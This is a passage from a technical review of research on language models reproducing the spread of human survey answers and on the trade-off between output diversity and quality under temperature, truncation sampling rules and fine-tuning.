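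No model can be expected to match the survey's shares exactly, because those shares are themselves estimates from a sample. To measure this noise, Suh and colleagues resampled the original respondents 1,000 times and computed how far each new sample's shares were from the original shares. The average distance was 0.031 for the Pew questions and 0.033 for the General Social Survey. It varies greatly with the size of the group, from 0.012 for white respondents to 0.089 for Muslims.

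The best fine-tuned model was therefore still about three times as far from the survey as another sample of the same people would be.

The paper's abstract claims that training narrows the gap between models and people by up to 46% compared with the baselines. The averages in the table don't support this. They show reductions of 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. A similar number appears for another measure, the share of the removable error (the part above the human floor) that training removed. For Llama-2-7B on the Pew questions, this share averaged 46.7% and was between 38% and 54% in each of the 22 groups.

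The training data had no age groups, but the model removed 44.7% of the removable error for them, about as much as for groups in the training data. It removed less of this error for people whose race was listed as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

A general improvement could produce these numbers even if the model ignored the description of the group, so Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for one group with the real answers of another. In the surveys, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six education levels, though it had trained on only two of them, while the model without fine-tuning did not.

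A quarter of the training data already gave 72% to 78% of the improvement. Extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B to 0.07, still more than twice the floor. That would take about 80,000 questions, which Pew would need about 60 years to ask at its panel's current pace. The estimate also extends a trend observed over only a fourfold range of data to 25 times as much data, so it mainly suggests that more of the same data won't be enough.

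Starting from the post-trained version of Llama-2-7B made little difference on the Pew questions (0.109 instead of 0.106) but gave worse results on the General Social Survey (0.148 instead of 0.121).

### From one country to many

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used nearly the same loss on the World Values Survey, with whole countries as the groups. They trained seven models on 46 countries and tested them on others, including all eight African countries in the data, and on questions about topics that were missing from the training set. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

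| Version | Old questions, African countries | New questions, familiar countries | New questions, African countries | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.613 |
| Fine-tuned, wrong country in prompt | 0.826 | 0.756 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Fine-tuned, right country | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.823 |

Predicting answers to new questions was harder than predicting answers from new countries. This makes sense, since a model that has learned how 46 countries answered a question can make a good first guess for another country.

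In a control where the prompt named the wrong country, the model kept 0.17 of the 0.21 points it had gained on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general spread their answers, and on new questions, naming the right country added only 0.02 to 0.03. The models' predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did. The gains carried over to a different international survey, run by Pew, where the same model rose from about 0.62 to 0.76. Cao and colleagues nevertheless warn against using any such model, specialized or not, to simulate survey results today.

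*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) trains the largest successor so far, using more than 12 million published distributions from about 40 countries. The model receives the national result and predicts only how a group differs from it. This task is much easier than SubPOP's because groups usually differ little from their country. Repeating the national figure for every group gives a total variation of only 0.056. On 278 new questions, nearly all from familiar surveys, the model reached 0.045, and a simple statistical rule that adds each group's typical difference from the national result reached 0.051.

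On a sample of new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which had no such training, did better than the specialized model (0.037 and 0.033 against 0.047, where lower is better). This suggests that specialized training matters less as models improve. Imam, who founded the company that sells the specialized model, doesn't disclose the training details or data sources, so others can't reproduce the result. But a seller has no reason to invent a result in which general-purpose models beat its own product.

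The cleanest test uses questions written after a model's training, because the model can't have seen the answers. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* collected new questions from pollsters in December 2025 and put them to 2,000 American adults and to a model given those adults' demographic details. It reports that the model failed to reproduce the human answers on both political and other topics. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so its interest in the result is the opposite of Imam's.

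### Too little disagreement

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models against seven surveys. Its benchmark covers the shares of answers to single questions, relations between two variables, predictions from several variables, the order of events in people's lives, and how that order depends on their circumstances. When the prompt gave only a few facts about each person, the models tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a small number of types.

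*AI as Respondent* found the same compression in ratings of imaginary families. People's ratings had a variance of 2.4 to 2.6, while five models' ratings had variances of 1.1 to 2.1, even though each model answered in the roles of many different people. The models got the direction of most effects right. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with more income and better communication.

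Xie and colleagues report preliminary evidence that fine-tuning on data from the field helps, but the effect depends on what the training rewards. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained Tulu 3 70B with DPO on individual answers to the World Values Survey and tested it on six new questions in 12 countries. The model predicted a person's exact answer 57.9% of the time, up from 49.7%. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% of the human value to 50%, and was 11% for Nigeria.

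Accuracy on individual answers rewards this kind of collapse. If 60% of people who fit a description say yes, a model that always says yes is right 60% of the time, while a perfectly calibrated model, which says yes 60% of the time, is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. In Ziaei's data, always giving each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, better than any model, even though the answers would have no spread within a country.

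Ziaei's main results use each model's most probable answer, which removes spread. But sampling at a temperature of one changed only 3.7% of the DPO model's answers, so its probabilities had collapsed too. This is consistent with the success of Skobelev and colleagues and of SubPOP, because their losses are lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people giving each answer, whereas DPO sharpens preferences.

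### Right shares, wrong people

A model can match every question's shares and still describe a population that doesn't exist. Suppose a survey asks about two policies, and half the population supports each:

| Support for the two policies | People | Model that answers each question separately | Model with two stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 10% | 25% | 0% |
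| Only the second | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Neither | 40% | 25% | 50% |

All three columns have 50% support for each policy, so both models would score perfectly on the measures used for SubPOP. Among people who support the first policy, 80% also support the second, compared with 50% and 100% in the two models. A campaign estimating how many voters want one policy without the other would get a badly wrong number from either model.

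*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares the correlations among 52 attitudes in 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. One of its measures is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension explains. With ordinary correlations, that share would be 80% for the people in the table, 50% for the model that answers separately, and 100% for the model with stereotypes.

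Predicting each group separately restores some of the relations between answers. If half the population belongs to a party whose members support each policy with probability 0.9, and the other half to one whose members do so with probability 0.1, independent answers within each party give 41% for both policies, 9% for each policy alone, and 41% for neither. These figures almost match the human column. Relations within a group are still missing. To recover them, the model has to be given a person's earlier answers before it produces the next one, which is how Spectrum Tuning trains models.

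### Flattened groups

The opposite danger is that the model infers too much from group membership. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that language models can't replace human participants because they can't portray identity groups. According to Ziaei's summary of this work (Wang et al., 2025), models that take on a demographic identity replace the differences within the group with a stereotype.

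National totals can hide this completely. Suppose two parties are the same size, and a policy has 60% support in one and 40% in the other. A model that puts the figures at 90% and 10% still gets the national figure of 50% right, but it shrinks the minority view in each party from 40% to 10%. Meister and colleagues found a real case in their book ratings. Asked how likely they were to read a given book, models playing Democrats answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time, when the real figure was 33%.

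Examples of the group's real answers greatly reduced that error, and SubPOP's even gains across 22 groups suggest that training on measured shares does too. Both remedies require data about the group. For a group that surveys rarely reach, the model may have only the stereotype to draw on, and the noise in small samples makes the stereotyping hard to notice. More detail about the person doesn't necessarily help. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found, according to Imam, that models rely on assumptions about a respondent's country and don't revise them when given further details.

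### Opinion moves on

A model learns the opinions of the years its training data came from. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that their survey dates from 2019 while their models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025, and nobody knows which year's opinions the models reproduce, or whether they blend opinions from several years.

Imam's results include a small test on surveys conducted after the base model's release, mostly with questions repeated from earlier rounds. The trained model's error was 0.046. Taking the new national figure and adding the group's gap from the national figure in the last survey gave an error of 0.041 without a language model. So for questions that pollsters ask regularly, it is hard to improve on estimates based on the last survey.

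Predicting the effect of an event or a policy is harder still. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The closeness of simulated answers to the human statistics was only weakly related to their accuracy in predicting the experiment's effects, and choosing models or prompts that matched the statistics better sometimes made the predictions worse.

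### Using simulations alongside real answers

Defenders of the method mostly claim less than its critics assume. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think the remaining problems are tractable and recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and exploratory research. Suh and colleagues propose using their models before the real survey to test a questionnaire or decide which groups to sample more heavily.

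*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) objects to relying on better prompts and fine-tuning for firm conclusions, because they come with no statistical guarantee. Correcting the model's estimate with a limited number of real answers can provide one. Suppose a model predicts 55% support among 10,000 simulated people. For 400 real respondents, it predicts 54%, but only 47% express support. The model is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 48%. This correction removes the average error even when the model predicts individual answers poorly. When it predicts them well, the corrected estimate is also more precise than one based on the 400 answers alone.

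*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed supply of human answers between training and this general kind of correction. Ziaei cites it as finding that simulation alone biased estimates by 24% to 86%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) also keeps real respondents in the analysis. It samples its predictions at a temperature of 0.6, which would turn a correct 70/30 split into about 80/20, an error that only real answers can reveal.

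### Should an assistant answer like a population?

In all of these uses, someone has asked for a simulation. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) raise a more general possibility, which they call *distributional pluralism*. Meister and colleagues describe a distributionally pluralistic model as one that is well calibrated to a group's distribution of responses. If asked a contested question many times, it would give each answer about as often as the group does.

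The case for reproducing the spread of opinion starts with how many millions of people use assistants. If 55% of the public favors one side of a moral question and the assistant always takes that side, the other 45% never hear their view from it. Post-training on averaged preferences tends to produce this result, because it turns a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. A pluralistic assistant would at least not shift public opinion toward one answer by repeating it.

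But a user who asks once gets one opinion, with no sign that it came up by chance or that a neighbor got the opposite one. The frequencies are visible only in the company's logs. The policy would be plainly wrong on factual questions, since an assistant shouldn't tell 20% of its users a falsehood because 20% of people believe it, and many political disputes are partly about facts. Popularity is also a poor reason to give someone advice. Somebody has to choose which population to match, and a view that is common among Americans may be fringe in Nigeria. Users can rarely tell which group was chosen.

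For most contested questions, an assistant can describe the disagreement in one reply instead of sampling a single opinion, giving the main positions and roughly how many people hold each. Every user then sees the minority's view, and the assistant can also point out which claims are false. Post-trained models are also better at stating percentages than at reproducing them through simulation. Distributional pluralism is still the right standard when the model stands in for people, as in a simulated electorate, because no voter answers by surveying both sides.

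## Must spreading answers make them worse?

A simulated voter can't hold a wrong opinion, but most questions have better and worse answers, and a model that varies its replies may give more of the worse ones for three separate reasons. The model may give answers other than its best guess, flatter probabilities may make nonsense more likely, and the training that taught it to vary its answers may have damaged its other skills. Only the loss from giving up the best guess is unavoidable, and it arises only on some questions.

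### Giving up the best guess

Suppose a question has one right answer, and three candidates are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that always gives the most likely candidate is right 60% of the time. As with predictions of individual survey answers, a model that samples in the correct proportions is right less often, $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=46\%$ of the time. Better training on frequencies can't close this 14-point gap, because the sampling model's frequencies are already perfect.

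The comparison changes if someone can use more than one answer:

| How the model answers | One answer is right | Five answers include the right one | The winner of a large vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the favorite | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion, 60/30/10 | 46% | 88% | 60% |
| Evenly among the three | 33% | 87% | 33% |

Five answers sampled in proportion to their probabilities include the right one 88% of the time, which is useful if there is a way to identify it, such as a program that tests code. The best split for five attempts is slightly more even and reaches 90%. A vote recovers the most likely answer, but only with a fair number of samples. The winner is right 52% of the time with five votes and just over 58% with 25.

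The last row shows that the proportions matter here too. An even split includes the right answer among five about as often, but it loses the information about which answer is most likely, and voting can't recover it.

Spreading answers doesn't lower their quality when all of them are equally good. Any mixture of African capitals is 100% correct, and no single draw from a bag of marbles is wrong. When the answers are all acceptable but some are better than others, spreading them lowers the average quality below that of the best answer. Three jokes rated 9, 8 and 7, told equally often, average 8, one point less than the best joke. Kulkarni and colleagues lost some accuracy this way when they spread solutions over five languages, because their model was better in some languages than in others.

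So spreading answers by the same amount can leave their quality unchanged on one prompt and make them much worse on another. This is a problem for any method that spreads answers equally on all prompts, the simplest of which is raising the temperature.

### One bad token is enough

Raising the temperature also risks ruining replies to questions where variety should do no harm. If each token has a probability $e$ of ruining the reply, a reply of $n$ tokens stays intact with probability $(1-e)^n$. For a 200-token reply, that probability is 82% at an error rate of 0.1%, 37% at 0.5%, and 13% at 1%. At the 0.5% rate, a one-token answer stays intact 99.5% of the time, so a temperature that works for a die roll may ruin a story. The formula is a simplification, since models sometimes recover from an odd word and sometimes follow it with more nonsense.

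Raising the temperature increases $e$ quickly because there are so many bad tokens. Suppose that at some step the model gives 90% to a favorite token, 1.1% to each of nine other valid tokens, and the remaining 0.1% to 50,000 invalid tokens in equal parts:

| Temperature | Favorite | Nine other valid tokens, together | Invalid tokens, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 18% | 1.7% |
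| 1.5 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 2 | 11% | 11% | 79% |

Each invalid token remains extremely unlikely, but together they become more likely than the valid tokens before the valid tokens are close to equally likely. At a temperature of 2, the most likely valid token is still nine times as likely as each of the others. After 20 steps like this one, 98% of replies would still be valid at a temperature of 1, 71% at 1.2, and about 1% at 1.5.

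### Good tokens far down the list

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in 14 language models. They define *validity* as the total probability a model gives to valid replies. To measure *diversity*, they remove the invalid replies and compute the entropy $H$ of the model's remaining answers. They then divide $e^{H}$, the effective number of different valid replies, by the number that exist. A model that names all 50 American states equally often has a diversity of 1, and a model that always says California has 0.02. The implied target is a uniform distribution, so a model that correctly reproduced a 70/30 split would score less than 1.

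They then distinguish two ways a model's token probabilities can be wrong. A model has *order calibration* if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has *shape calibration*, a stricter condition, if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid replies that continue from it. Baldelli and colleagues use their trie to compute this same target when all answers should be equally likely.

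To test the order in which a model ranks tokens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B write very short stories. They forced it to use a particular token at one step, let it finish with its most probable continuation, and had a judge model rate the result from 1 to 10. One story began with "In". The top-ranked next token was "2045", which led to a good story about the last library. The token ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and also led to a story rated 10. The 508th was a Chinese word that spoiled the sentence, and the 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story". A token ranked 35,007th began a good story set in Darth Vader's castle.

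Any rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens and drops the rest must therefore lose some valid tokens or admit some invalid ones. The losses multiply with each step, so if a strict cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each step, only 12% of the valid replies are still reachable after 20 steps. The researchers prove a general version of this result and found that the trade-off got worse over the three consecutive tokens they examined. Larger models did only slightly better. When at least 80% of the kept tokens had to be valid, the share of valid continuations still reachable was low and did not rise reliably with model size.

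The judge was strict, which makes the order look worse. A token counted as valid only if the finished text scored about 9 or more. The opening "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" is odd but readable, and it would fail because it scored 8. The judge's labels matched human labels 81% of the time.

Another experiment replaced ordinary sampling for the first two tokens with draws from tokens already known to lead to valid text. The average dissimilarity of the outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff rule and 0.25 with no cutoff. The results varied considerably, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15. The gain also can't be credited entirely to better ordering, because the draws corrected the shape too by giving all the valid tokens equal chances.

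### Why a perfect order is not enough

Even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one, temperature alone can't make the valid tokens equally likely without also producing invalid ones. Suppose a model has to write a random digit, the ten digits hold the top ten ranks, and each token's probability is a fixed fraction of that of the token ranked just above it. To keep the total probability of everything below the tenth rank to 1%, that fraction has to be 0.63. The top digit then appears 37% of the time and the tenth 0.6%, which gives 5.6 effective choices, or a diversity of 0.56. For four digits in a row, validity is 96%, but diversity is only $0.56^4\approx0.10$.

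Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that under this assumption, diversity falls exponentially with the number of steps at which the model has a choice. As the required validity approaches 100%, the maximum possible diversity falls by at least half with each such step. Real token probabilities follow the assumed curve only roughly, but the researchers saw the same pattern when they computed exact probabilities for sequences of two, three and four random digits from Olmo 3 7B. Keeping the output valid reduced diversity more for longer sequences.

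If exactly ten tokens were valid, software given that number could keep only the ten top-ranked tokens and then raise the temperature to any level. The researchers tried this on tasks where they could count the valid tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random state, keeping the right number of tokens brought validity and diversity to about 1. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the standard rules failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. When a sequence of digits also had to satisfy a condition on its sum, keeping the right number of tokens was not enough, because the model ranked some invalid digits above valid ones.

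Choosing evenly among tokens is also not quite the same as choosing evenly among answers. If "New" is a single token, giving every first token the same probability makes Alaska four times as likely as New Mexico, which shares its first token with New York, New Jersey and New Hampshire.

### Cutting off the tail

Real software has to guess where the valid tokens end. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Min-p*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the favorite's. In the example with 50,000 invalid tokens, applying these rules after raising the temperature to 2 gives the following:

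| Rule | Valid tokens kept | Invalid tokens kept | Chance of an invalid token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50,000 | 79% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 10 | about 47,000 | 78% |
| Top-k, 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.2% |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Top-p does badly because the invalid tokens now hold most of the probability, so it has to include them to reach 95%. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) makes this criticism of both top-p and min-p. It argues that temperature should affect only the variety among plausible tokens, and proposes a rule that chooses those tokens independently of temperature.

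Min-p seems to work well here because the example has a wide gap between valid and invalid tokens, but the story that began with "In" has no such gap. Min-p can also remove the answers that someone wants more of. At a temperature of 1, it would drop all nine less common valid tokens, since 1.1% is less than a twentieth of 90%. At a temperature of 2, it keeps all ten, but the favorite still gets 50% and each of the others gets 5.5%.

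The evidence that min-p helps in practice is disputed. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that it gives better quality and diversity than other methods, partly on the basis of human ratings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (*Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, 2025) found that the original analysis had left out a third of the ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

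Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each cutoff rule. When they tried the same number of settings for each method, min-p did about as well as the others. With a second prompt format, it scored higher for 2 of 12 models. The ratings came from only about 50 people, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that the original claim of consistent superiority lacks support.

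The only rating result that held up was for quality, compared with plain sampling at a temperature of 3, where plain sampling breaks down. A larger comparison, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026), suggests that this is not a coincidence. La Rosa tested 13 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

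In the models that lost the most accuracy, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. For three of the six, the replies that did reach an answer at temperature 1.3 were about as accurate as replies made up of the most probable tokens. We would expect this if most of the loss came from nonsense rather than from models giving up their best guess.

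Cutoff rules helped models that had lost accuracy at high temperature. La Rosa tried the rules on four of these fragile models, and the best rule brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On six robust models, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. Each task had only 50 questions, so the true gains could be as large as about nine points.

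The temperature at which a model breaks down also depends on its training. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but had different post-training, and Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama lost 38.

According to La Rosa, *Control the Temperature* (2025) attributes worse results in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. That would explain why a single temperature for the whole reply works poorly, since a story can begin in many ways but an addition has only one correct result.

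La Rosa measured accuracy, not diversity, so his results show that cutoff rules can preserve accuracy at a high temperature, but not that the extra variety is worth having. None of these rules uses a target distribution. They can remove nonsense, but the model's most likely answer will remain the most likely even when another answer should be.

### Losing other skills in training

Fine-tuning can correct that preference without raising the temperature, but it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. The clearest example is GPT-OSS-20B, which lost almost all its ability to solve grade-school math problems after Baldelli and colleagues trained it on random numbers.

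The damage could come from general drift, in which many small changes make the model worse at everything, or from a habit of answering immediately, as Baldelli and colleagues suspect. General drift should raise the model's *perplexity* on ordinary text, which measures how poorly it predicts that text. But GPT-OSS-20B's perplexity fell from 104 to 100 with soft targets and to 70 with hard targets, so the habit of answering immediately is the more plausible explanation.

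Low-rank adapters, the small added matrices that many of these experiments train, did not prevent this. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter like theirs has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how complicated a change can be, but learning to answer immediately may be a simple change. The limit also doesn't seem to hinder learning the frequencies much, since Skobelev and colleagues also trained only low-rank adapters and were able to reproduce the spread of survey answers.

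A KL penalty toward the original model limits drift directly, but it matters which prompts it covers. Suppose it covers the same prompts as the frequency training. If both terms are forward KL divergences and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best compromise is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{p^*(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1+\beta},$$

where $p^*$ is the target and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. Olmo 3 Think put 69% on the digit 3 when asked for a random digit. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model would still put 15% on it, and with $\beta=1$ about 40%. The penalty preserves part of the very preference that the training is supposed to remove.

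This conflict doesn't arise on other prompts, such as math problems, because the frequency target doesn't apply to them. A penalty on those prompts takes extra computing time but doesn't make the frequencies less accurate. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data works in a similar way. If some of the examples are worked math problems, a model that starts answering immediately has a higher loss on them, and training pushes it back toward working through the problem first. Using the original model's own correct solutions as the examples would avoid also teaching it a new style.

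There are good reasons to try these remedies, but little evidence that they work in frequency training. Jiang and colleagues used a loss that compares the model with its original version, and math scores held up in their occupation experiments, but their much lower learning rate may be the reason. The damage also isn't inevitable. When adapters were the only remedy used, training on random numbers raised Qwen3-14B's combined score on five tests of general ability from 0.68 to 0.72 with either kind of target, but lowered Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.36 to about 0.30.

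### Spreading answers only when asked

An adapter of any size also leaves the original weights unchanged, so software can switch it off and get back exactly the original model. The software could switch the adapter on for requests such as "pick a random city" and leave it off for math, which would avoid both the damaged skills and the loss from giving up the best guess.

The result then depends on how well the software decides when to switch. If it wrongly applied the adapter to 5% of math problems, GPT-OSS-20B would solve about 59% of all math problems instead of the original's 62%. For the question with chances of 60/30/10, sampling by mistake 5% of the time would lower the chance of a correct answer by less than one percentage point. Occasional errors therefore do much less harm than leaving the adapter on all the time.

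Developers could also train a single model to make this distinction by mixing requests for a random African capital, which would have a target spread over many answers, with questions such as "What is the capital of Senegal?", which would have only one. The model would then also learn when not to vary its answers from the same ordinary data that protects its other skills.

The difficult cases are requests that never mention randomness. Someone who asks what to cook for dinner may welcome a different suggestion each time, but someone who asks which medicine to take should get the best answer. A switch triggered by the word "random" would treat both requests the same way. Baldelli and colleagues think fine-tuning is most useful when the task only implies the desired spread, but this is also when it is hardest to tell whether the user wants any spread.
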